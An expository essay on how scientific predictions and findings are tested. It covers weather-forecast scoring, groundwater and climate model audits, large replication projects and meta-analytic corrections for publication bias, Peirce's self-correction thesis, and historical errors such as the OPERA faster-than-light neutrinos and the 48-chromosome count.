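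### Scoring weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day. A single dry day doesn't refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, but forecasters can score a long series. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For $N$ forecasts it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of rain on day $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

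Suppose a forecaster's record over 1,000 days is as follows:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

When the forecaster says 80%, the squared error is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. When the forecaster says 20%, these figures are reversed. The score is therefore

$$\frac{300(0.04) + 200(0.64) + 100(0.64) + 400(0.04)}{1{,}000} = 0.22$$

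It rained on 40% of the days, so someone who said 40% every day would have scored 0.24. The forecaster did only slightly better.

The forecasts of 20% are accurate, but the event occurred on only 60% of the days given a forecast of 80%. The forecaster can recalibrate by announcing 60% whenever the weather model gives 80%. Calibration in this sense means matching stated probabilities to frequencies, without changing the model. On the same 1,000 days, the corrected forecasts would have scored 0.20, which doubles the advantage over always saying 40%. But the forecaster should judge the correction on new days, because it was bound to improve the score on the days used to derive it.

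Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $p$ but announces $q$, the expected score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $q = p$.

In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes argues that successful prediction in science has mostly been limited to short, repetitive processes with few variables, and that scientists usually achieved it by correcting earlier failures. Weather forecasters get hundreds of chances a year to make such corrections, but someone predicting groundwater or climate decades ahead gets very few.

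Adding detail to a model doesn't make up for this. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox", in which a more realistic model is harder to test, because modellers must measure or guess the value of every quantity they add. She cites a 1973 analysis of models of how radioactive substances move through ecosystems. Models with more variables had less systematic bias, but the measurement errors in those variables added up and made the predictions more uncertain.

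### A groundwater forecast in Arizona

Hydrologists sometimes compare an old model's predictions with what happened, which they call a post-audit. Leonard Konikow of the US Geological Survey published one in 1986 on a model of two river basins in central Arizona, where people were pumping out groundwater faster than rain replaced it. Another hydrologist had calibrated the model with about 40 years of data, up to 1964, and used it to predict how far water levels would fall over the next ten years.

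Konikow compared the predictions with measurements from 77 wells. The model had overestimated the fall by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), with a standard deviation of 47 feet across the wells.

Calibrating the model against forty years of data had not revealed how badly it would predict water levels over the next ten. People pumped much less water than the modeller assumed, which was enough to explain the average error. But the largest errors didn't occur where the assumed pumping was most wrong, so Konikow suspected that the model also had other faults, such as treating a three-dimensional body of groundwater as two-dimensional.

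Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which none of the groundwater models had predicted accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood how the system worked or had failed to foresee a later change. Five cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and all date from before 1993, but they are a good reason not to treat a close fit to past data as evidence that a model will forecast equally well.

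### Climate projections and later temperatures

Climate projections can also fail because people don't behave as the projections assumed. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some old projections assumed that the air would contain 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020. The real figure was about 414, so those projections would have been too warm even if their physics had been perfect.

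In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of error. They compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They didn't use the models' reconstructions of earlier temperatures, because modellers may have known those temperatures when they adjusted their models.

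They first compared the projected rate of warming with the actual rate. They then compared how strongly temperature responded to forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. If the temperature rises by $\Delta T$ while human activity changes the forcing by $\Delta F$, the implied response to a doubling of carbon dioxide is

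$$3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

because a doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. A modeller who gets the physics right but expects too many emissions will overestimate $\Delta T$ and $\Delta F$ together, and the ratio will still be about right.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the actual rate of warming, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. In the second comparison, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

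The best-known projection is by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, who published three scenarios in 1988. Scenario B, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons (gases that include the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response to a given forcing was about 21% too strong, which is within the margin of error. More than half of the excess warming therefore came from the assumed emissions.

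Several projections from the 1970s were right partly by luck. The modellers ignored the delay in warming that occurs because the oceans absorb heat, so their models responded too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that modellers often can't detect such a cancellation, but researchers could in this case because they had separate estimates of the forcing.

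Even so, the early projections passed a demanding test. Scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would not have predicted the later warming.

The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections is weaker evidence than it looks, because uncertainty about forcing widens the margins and makes consistency easier to achieve. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, and the average was 0.69 in both comparisons. Five of the 17 projections come from two papers by Hansen's group, so they aren't 17 independent tests. A model that predicts the global average temperature well may still be inadequate for other purposes, such as predicting rainfall in one region.

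More recent data are closer to Hansen's projection. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, reports observed warming of 0.23°C per decade since 1984, compared with 0.29°C in Scenario B. The projected rate is now about 26% higher than the observed rate, although the starting year differs from the one Hausfather and colleagues used.

Newer climate models are not always better. CMIP6, the international model comparison that began around 2019, included an unusually large number of models that warm very strongly when carbon dioxide rises. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average of the CMIP6 models has warmed about 25% faster than the real world since 1970. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore didn't use the plain average for its 2021 report. According to RealClimate, the IPCC instead gave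 more weight, for the first time, to models that reproduced the observations well.

*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) uses climate models as an example of adequacy for purpose, because scientists gave some of them less weight for future warming but not for certain other variables. But once scientists have selected models for their fit to past warming, that fit is no longer an independent test. A model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide can also match the past if it exaggerates the cooling effect of air pollution, and the two errors will stop cancelling when the air gets cleaner. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* reports new research that casts doubt on the selection. Temperatures measured after the selection will be a better test of the models than further comparisons with the past.

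### When models agree

Climate modellers copy code from one another, use the same equations and calibrate with the same data, so their models may share errors. If 30 models predict nearly the same warming, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 30 independent readings from different instruments.

Suppose that each of $n$ models has a typical error of $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average is then

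$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If 30 models each have a typical error of 1°C and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.18°C. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of 0.72°C, about the same as the average of two independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not reduce this below 0.71°C.

The spread of the models' predictions doesn't measure the error they share. In this example, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.71°C. Someone who treated them as independent would divide this by $\sqrt{30}$ and report a standard error of 0.13°C, less than a fifth of the true figure.

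In 2013 Reto Knutti and colleagues compared the output of many climate models and arranged the models in a family tree. Models from the same institution, or with shared code, tended to produce similar climates. A plain average gives a family of six models six times the weight of a single model, even if the six differ only slightly.

It does little harm for models to share an assumption if there is strong separate evidence for it. All climate models rely on the conservation of energy, for example, and that is no reason to trust them less. Clouds are a more serious concern. Most are smaller than the blocks into which a global model divides the air, so modellers have to approximate their effects. If all the approximations are wrong in the same direction, comparing the models won't reveal the error, but measuring real clouds might.

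## Replication projects and pooled studies

Researchers can get independent evidence about a published claim by testing it again on new data. This is called replication. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported replications of 100 published studies. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychology's Largest Replication Effort Reveals Low Rates of Reproducibility*, only 36% of the replications gave statistically significant results, with rates of about 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology.

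### The SCORE project

A newer project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), covered fields from economics to sociology. Its organisers began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. They picked one claim from most of these papers and several from 200 of them. Every claim had to be a positive result, usually one with a p-value below 0.05.

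From then on the selection was not random, because each replication needed a team with the right skills, enough money and enough time. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims from them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in *Nature* that April.

The teams used the original materials where they could and published their plans in advance. Independent reviewers checked each plan, and so did an author of the original paper if one agreed to. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for 66 they found existing data that the original researchers hadn't used. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size.

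A replication succeeded on the main measure if it gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. If a team tested three claims from one paper and two succeeded, the paper counted as two thirds of a success. By this count, 80.8 of the 164 papers succeeded, or 49.3% (95% interval 43.8% to 54.7%). When every claim counted equally, 151 of 274 claims succeeded, or 55.1%. For about one paper in ten, the replication gave a significant result with the opposite pattern.

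The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that goes with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

The figure of 99.6% overstates how decisive the replications were, because it was calculated by assuming that the true effects were as large as the original papers reported. A replication with the median 545 observations would almost always produce a significant result if the true correlation were 0.25, but would have only about a 65% chance of doing so if it were 0.10. Some of the failed replications may therefore have tested real effects that are much smaller than originally reported.

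### Why effects shrink

Effects would shrink somewhat in replications even if every original study were honest and competent. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams each collect 206 observations, the median in the original studies. A team needs a correlation of about 0.14 to reach significance, so every significant positive result is an overestimate. About 30% of the teams get one, and their correlations average 0.18. If other researchers replicate only those studies, they will find 0.10 on average, and many of their results won't be significant.

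Statisticians call this regression to the mean. SCORE replicated only positive results, so Tyner and colleagues expected some of it. To estimate the effect of this selection, they checked all the outcomes in 200 papers and found that about 2,747 of 3,066 (89.6%) were significant. Selecting positive results therefore excluded only about one published result in ten. If stronger selection inflated the original effects, it happened earlier, when researchers decided what to report and journals decided what to publish.

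### Thirteen measures of success

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen yes-or-no measures of success, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. An invented pair of studies with SCORE's median figures shows how the measures can disagree. The original finds a correlation of 0.25 in 206 observations, and the replication finds 0.10 in 545. Six of the measures give these results:

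| The replication succeeds if | Invented pair | SCORE papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| the two studies pooled give a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
| its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Success | 69% |
| its estimate is in the range predicted from the original, allowing for random error in both | Success, narrowly | 51% |
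| it is significant with the same pattern | Success | 49.3% |
| its estimate is inside the original's 95% interval | Failure | 39% |
| the original estimate is inside its own 95% interval | Failure | 28.6% |

The first measure is generous because it counts the original result, which was selected for being positive, as evidence. The last is strict because it ignores random error in the original estimate and counts a replication as a failure even if the effect is much larger than before. The measures also cover different sets of papers because some papers didn't suit every statistical analysis.

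In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens (2026) objects to having so many methods and argues that replicators should ask the same question as the original researchers. Researchers usually claim that an effect exists and often that it has a certain size, so a replicator should test for significance and then compare the sizes. For the invented pair, the two results together are more useful than either alone, because they show that there is an effect in the same direction but that it is probably smaller than the original study reported.

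But a better measure can't make up for a shortage of data, and one original study and one replication often contain too little information. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like SCORE's and found that, at typical sample sizes, none of the methods could be used to tell reliably whether a replication had succeeded.

López-Nicolás therefore estimated each effect's size from both studies together, using methods that correct for likely bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. They were significantly different from zero in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, depending on the method. So more of the effects may be real than the 49.3% suggests, but the percentage varies widely with the correction used.

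The choice of measure also complicates comparisons between projects. Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, examined 31 replication projects and found no overall improvement over time. They also found signs that projects were more likely to report how often the confidence intervals of the original and replication studies overlapped when that rate was extreme, so replication research may itself have a selective reporting problem.

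### Why no replication is exact

A replication always differs from the original in some way. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test a claim about political behaviour. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which facts about Obama mattered, and the original claim may not specify them. A failed replication therefore raises Duhem's problem again, since the replicators may have changed something important.

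Small differences in procedure can change the result of a replication. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect was 1.49 in Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The first replication found 0.17. The replicators then matched the original more closely in minor details, such as how varied the examples were, and the last of four further attempts found 0.71.

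But differences between laboratories don't usually have such large effects. *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology* covers 68 sets of replications in which many laboratories repeated the same study. In 48 of them, the results didn't vary significantly more than chance would explain. The projects had only 43% power on average to detect slight variation, but they would usually have detected moderate or large variation. A change of participants or location is therefore unlikely to explain most failed replications. The evidence is weaker for changes in procedure, because the laboratories in each project followed a shared one.

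A successful replication can also mislead, since both studies may share a bias, for example from the same faulty questionnaire.

### Many analysts, one set of data

Replicators usually keep the original method of analysis, so they may never learn that another reasonable method gives a different answer. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion study from SCORE, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They recruited 457 analysts, who carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. At least five analysts worked separately on each study. They received the paper, its data and one claim, and tested the claim however they thought best.

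Only 34% of the reanalyses' estimates were within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's $d$, and 57% were within 0.20. The conclusions agreed more often, with 74% of the reanalyses supporting the original claim, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite effect.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst supported the original conclusion. If five analysts each had an independent 74% chance of supporting a claim, all five would have supported only about 22 of the claims, so some claims seem more robust than others. The analysts unanimously supported nearly half of the claims from experiments but less than a third of those from observational studies, perhaps because experimenters control more variables and leave analysts fewer choices.

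Studies with larger samples were no more robust, and analysts who rated themselves as experts disagreed with the original papers about as often as other analysts did. A standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of analysis, because researchers calculate it as if only one analysis were possible.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a mean of 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues can't tell whether the original researchers favoured large effects or the new analysts favoured small ones. The analysts had read the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the same methods, but some may have wanted to find something new. The sample excluded papers whose data were unavailable and papers that failed an attempt to reproduce the published result, so the wider literature may be less robust than the papers sampled.

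### Reproducing the published numbers

In a reproduction, researchers rerun the original analysis on the original data. This should give the same numbers, since there is no new random error, but researchers often lack the data to try. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in SCORE. Researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. Where the original researchers had shared both data and code, the figures were 77% and 91%.

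Researchers have become more willing to share their work, but problems remain in recent papers. The Institute for Replication, an international network that checks published research, examined 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, give these results:

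| Starting point | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final data set | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Researchers turn raw data into a final data set by removing some participants, correcting entries and constructing new variables. They were much less likely to share this work than the final analysis, and the raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of the articles. Many of the failures in the second row may therefore be due to missing files rather than false results.

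The teams also found a coding error or a reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but about a quarter of all the articles had a problem that could affect the estimates or their interpretation. Preregistration was common, but of 50 articles with a preregistered study, 42 departed from the plan in some way, and 17 of those 42 disclosed none of the changes.

### How meta-analysis combines studies

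When several studies have tested the same claim, researchers can combine the results in a meta-analysis. The simplest method is a weighted average in which each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so precise studies count for more. Suppose three studies measure how many points a tutoring programme adds to pupils' exam scores:

| Study | Gain in points | Standard error | Weight |
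|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1/16 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted average is

$$\frac{10 \times \tfrac{1}{16} + 4 \times \tfrac14 + 2 \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac14 + 1} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or about 0.87, so the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 4.5 points. This is slightly narrower than the interval from study C alone.

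The calculation assumes that the programme has the same true effect in all three studies. To check this, the researchers divide each study's distance from the average by its standard error, square the result and add up the squares. Chance alone would give a total of about 2, one less than the number of studies. Here the total is 4.2, so the true effects may differ, which statisticians call heterogeneity. For example, the programme might work better with younger pupils.

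A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this. A common method uses the excess over 2 to estimate how much the true effects vary, and gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The researchers add the square of this number to the square of each standard error and calculate new weights. The average rises to 3.8 points, and the interval widens to between 0.5 and 7.1. With only three studies, the estimate of 2.1 is very rough.

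The average rises because the weights are now more equal, and study A, the least precise, has 14% of the total weight instead of 5%. That is reasonable if tutoring worked better in study A. But A may have been published only because its result was large. A study with a standard error of 4 needs a gain of nearly 8 points to be significant, and similar studies with smaller gains may have gone unpublished.

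This is publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish significant results more often than nonsignificant ones. Adding more studies doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with a true correlation of 0.10, suppose that journals print only the significant positive results. A meta-analysis of 100 such results would give a correlation of about 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.19.

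### Meta-analyses and multi-laboratory replications

Researchers can look for this error by comparing a meta-analysis with a large preregistered replication, in which many laboratories follow one plan and publish the result whatever it is. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson made this comparison for 15 topics in psychology. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect than the replication in 12 of them, and the meta-analytic effects were nearly three times as large as the replication effects on average.

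A more recent case is infants' preference for the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 840 infants put the effect at 0.67 in Cohen's $d$ (95% interval 0.57 to 0.76). A replication in 67 laboratories with 2,329 infants put it at 0.35 (0.29 to 0.42). Both found a preference, but their estimates of its size differ by much more than their margins of error.

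Kvarven and colleagues also tried three established corrections for publication bias. One adds imaginary studies to make the spread of results symmetrical. The second uses the trend between effect size and standard error to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. The third estimates how strongly journals favour significant results and adjusts for it. None brought the meta-analytic estimates much closer to the replication results.

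They concluded that the corrections don't work well enough. Lewis and colleagues reply that this assumes publication bias caused the gap between the pooled and replication effects. They ran a worst-case test on 13 of the topics by excluding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. If journals favour studies only for being significant, the remaining studies should not overstate the effect. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but for 62% of the topics it was still larger than in the replication.

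Lewis and colleagues therefore think that some of the gap is real. One topic was whether people become friendlier towards a group after imagining a conversation with one of its members. In the published studies, researchers chose a group that suited the local situation. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites asked about Muslims, although they were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differed. A standard procedure may produce a weaker effect than one adapted to the participants.

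This explanation is plausible but mostly untested. The worst-case test may also miss some bias, because if journals prefer results that just miss significance to results near zero, the effects in the remaining studies would be inflated too. The meta-analyses were still informative, since topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72.

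### Whether better corrections close the gap

Different correction methods work best under different conditions, and a researcher rarely knows which conditions apply. In *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) therefore average over several methods and give more weight to those that predict the published results better. *No need to choose*, the Bayesian Spectacles post announcing the method, reports that it did well when its developers tested it against Kvarven's replications.

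Conclusions about a whole field can depend on the choice of correction. An earlier analysis of 433 meta-analyses in psychology chose one correction for each set of conditions and found that effects fell only slightly on average. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* applies the averaging method to the same data and concludes that more than 60% of the meta-analyses notably overstate the evidence.

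Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the averaging method pulls estimates towards zero twice, through the prior for the size of the effect and through the weight it gives to a model with no effect. It may therefore shrink real effects too much. This shrinkage also weakens the comparison with Kvarven's replications, since any method that shrinks estimates will look good where the published effects were too large. A fairer test would include topics where the meta-analysis was about right.

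Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy describe another correction in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017). It estimates from the data how much more likely significant results are to be published than other results. They applied it to the 2015 psychology replications. The corrected estimates matched the replications fairly well where the original result was barely significant, but less well where it was strong.

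To forecast what each laboratory in a replication will find, Li and colleagues assume a value for the severity of publication bias rather than estimating it from a small set of published studies. Evidence from many other meta-analyses can inform this value. In simulations with strong publication bias, their corrected 95% intervals contained many more of the replication results than uncorrected ones did, but still fewer than 95%.

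Li and colleagues also made forecasts for a real project in which 33 laboratories tested whether infants prefer characters who help others. None of their four forecasting models, with or without the correction, produced 95% intervals that contained 95% of the laboratories' results. The laboratories had used the same procedure and materials, so Li and colleagues suspect that the results varied for reasons nobody had measured. They suggest that future projects deliberately vary conditions, such as the infants' age, between laboratories to find out which ones change the effect.

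## How scientific errors are found and corrected

Replications and meta-analyses can reveal that a published result was wrong, but often only after people have relied on it for years. Charles Sanders Peirce thought that induction deserves trust anyway, because it corrects its own mistakes. An inductive conclusion may be wrong at any stage, he wrote, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". Most commentators have doubted this claim, but Mayo (2005) defends it in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*.

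### Peirce's thesis

Peirce had extensive experience with measurement errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he worked for over thirty years for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, where he measured gravity with pendulums, often of his own design. For Peirce, induction was essentially inferring the make-up of a population from a random sample.

Suppose 60% of the pebbles in Bernoulli's urn are white, but someone draws ten, finds eight white ones and estimates the share at 80%. If the person keeps drawing and keeps using the observed share as the estimate, the error will shrink, and Bernoulli's theorem gives the rate. The person doesn't need a prior probability for each possible urn. Peirce distrusted such priors and wrote that they would make sense only "if universes were as plentiful as blackberries", so that we could count how many of them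 fit a given theory.

However, the guarantee does not limit how many draws it takes to reach the truth. Guessing 0% for the first million draws and then using the observed share will also reach the truth eventually.

Peirce thought the weakest kind of induction was the "pooh-pooh argument", which accepts a claim merely because nobody has found evidence against it. Russell's turkey reasoned like this. Mayo remarks that such an induction may correct itself, "but with a bang". Peirce excluded it from science. He wanted scientists to test predictions that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false, and preferably predictions unlike the observations that first suggested the hypothesis.

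### Laudan's objection

The American philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the thesis in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981). In its strong form, the thesis holds that scientific method will eventually refute a false theory and then supply another that is closer to the truth. Laudan argued that Peirce had shown this at most for estimating proportions.

In the urn example, the same draws show that 80% was too high and provide a better estimate. Evidence against a theory rarely provides a better theory. Astronomers knew from 1859 that something was wrong with their account of Mercury's orbit, but decades of searching for Vulcan did not lead them to general relativity. Laudan also describes a weaker thesis, which requires only that scientists can tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth than the refuted theory, but someone still has to think of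 the replacement.

Peirce's later writings contain a partial answer. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, emphasises that Peirce came to see induction as one part of a cycle in which scientists guess at an explanation (Peirce called this abduction), deduce predictions from it, test them and guess again. Bakalis's main example is the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who went through four hypotheses about combustion before chemists accepted his oxygen theory. This is a fair description of how better theories arise, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will make the right guess. Bakalis defends gradual correction but gives up Peirce's claim that inquiry must converge on the truth.

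### Mayo's reply

Mayo thinks critics have misunderstood what Peirce meant by the long run. Suppose ten well-calibrated scales all show that a person has gained no weight. We believe them because they would very probably have revealed a gain if there had been one, not because an eleventh and twelfth reading would slightly improve the estimate. Mayo therefore takes Peirce's thesis to be about severe tests, which have a high chance of exposing an error in the inquiry at hand.

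Mayo adds that induction can correct its own data and assumptions. One of Peirce's examples was a census in which far more men gave their age as 21 than as 20, although people who misreport their age usually prefer round numbers. Peirce concluded that some men under 21 were claiming to be of age. A statistician can estimate how many did so and move them back to the younger age groups, which makes the table more accurate than the answers it came from.

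Peirce also considered what happens when a sample isn't quite random. Suppose that pebbles of one colour are twice as likely to come out of the urn as pebbles of the other, but we don't know which colour. If two thirds of a very large sample are white, the true share could be 50% or 80%. This is much vaguer than before but still informative. If 99% of the sample is white, the true share could be 98% or 99.5%. Peirce recommended taking a second sample by another method, which would probably go wrong in a different way. If the two agree, Mayo quotes him as saying, "they may be presumed to be near the truth".

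These corrections show that a conclusion can be more reliable than the data behind it, but each depends on outside knowledge. Peirce could detect the false ages because he knew roughly how ages in a population should be distributed. If every man had added one year to his age, there would have been no suspicious peak at 21.

Mayo's argument about calibration has the same weakness. Mayo says that a scale that is right for known weights must also be right for unknown ones, unless our ignorance affects the scale. But a balance calibrated with steel weights gives the wrong mass for aluminium because air buoys up aluminium more than steel of the same mass, and this happens whether or not anyone knows the aluminium's mass. The philosopher Uygun Tunc proposes that a test becomes more severe as researchers reduce the risk that something other than the hypothesis explains the result. That is a sensible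 way to deal with Duhem's problem, but researchers must first think of the other explanations.

Mayo's reply also leaves the second half of Laudan's objection unanswered, since a severe test can expose a false theory without suggesting a better one. So Peirce's claim that the method *must* correct the error is too strong, though it can do so if someone finds the right check.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

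In September 2011 the OPERA team at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported that neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock, had arrived from CERN 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres. The team gave a random error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, which combine to about 10.1, so the result was six sigma from the speed of light. If the errors were normally distributed and the team had estimated them correctly, the chance of neutrinos seeming that early would be about one in a billion.

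The physicists spent six months looking for a mistake, then called the result an anomaly and asked others to check it. They also knew of contrary evidence from a supernova seen in 1987, whose neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. If those neutrinos had been faster by the proportion OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had far less energy than CERN's, so the two results could in theory both be right.

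One possible source of error was the length of CERN's pulses. Each lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell when during the pulse a particular neutrino had left, so the team had to match the pattern of departures to the pattern of arrivals. That autumn CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from them, on average 62.1 nanoseconds early. The new experiment ruled out the suspected error and made the anomaly look stronger.

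Both experiments, however, used the same clock. In February 2012 the team announced that a fibre-optic cable carrying the GPS time signal had been loose, which delayed the signal and made the journey look about 73 nanoseconds too short. A second fault, in an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had partly offset this error.

The team found the loose cable by examining its equipment, and a neighbouring detector helped show how long the fault had lasted. Some cosmic-ray particles pass through both detectors, and comparing the recorded times showed that OPERA's clock had been off from 2008 to 2011 by an amount that matched the anomaly. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) then reported, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam*, that seven neutrinos recorded from the short pulses by another Gran Sasso detector had travelled, on average, at the speed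 of light.

The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a random error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. The analysis used 15,223 neutrinos, but using more would not have revealed the loose cable.

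### Dust that looked like gravitational waves

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in its first fraction of a second. If so, the expansion should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. BICEP2 found such a pattern. The team reported that the data excluded a universe without these waves at seven sigma, or 5.9 sigma after subtracting its best estimate of the effect of dust.

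Dust in our own galaxy also emits polarised microwaves and can produce the same pattern. Astronomers can tell the two apart by observing at several frequencies, because dust gets brighter relative to the background as the frequency rises. BICEP2 observed only at 150 gigahertz. In the published paper, a comparison with an older telescope's data at 100 gigahertz gave only 1.7-sigma evidence against dust. BICEP2 therefore provided very strong evidence that the pattern existed but weak evidence about its cause.

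The team relied on models to estimate the amount of dust. One model used a preliminary map that the team had copied from a conference slide by scientists working on the Planck satellite. Other physicists soon questioned this, and when the paper appeared in June, the team conceded that dust might explain the whole signal. In September the Planck scientists published measurements at 353 gigahertz, where dust is much brighter, which implied that there was about enough dust to explain it. Early in 2015 the two teams published a joint analysis, which found no significant evidence of the waves.

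By then another telescope at the South Pole had detected the same pattern at 150 gigahertz. This replicated the original detection, and the pattern was real. Further observations at that frequency would have raised the statistical significance above seven sigma, but they would not have shown whether gravitational waves or dust produced the pattern.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. He had examined thin slices of testicular tissue under a microscope, where the chromosomes were crowded together and hard to separate. Two years earlier he had published counts ranging from 45 to 48, with 46 in the clearest cells. Other scientists also counted 48, and the number went into the textbooks.

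Better preparations did not immediately correct the miscount of human chromosomes. In 1952 T. C. Hsu described swelling cells with a dilute salt solution so that their chromosomes spread apart. Hsu could see the chromosomes much more clearly, but still reported 48.

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, corrected the human chromosome count in 1956. They combined a similar solution with a drug that stops cells from dividing at the stage when the chromosomes are easiest to count. In lung cells from four embryos, they almost always counted 46. Their claim was much more cautious than those in the textbooks. They wrote that they did not wish to generalise their finding to all humans, although that conclusion was hard to avoid. Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed the count within months in testicular tissue, the kind Painter had used.

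Tjio and Levan also mentioned that colleagues had earlier studied embryonic liver cells and repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes, but had suspended the work because they couldn't find the other two.

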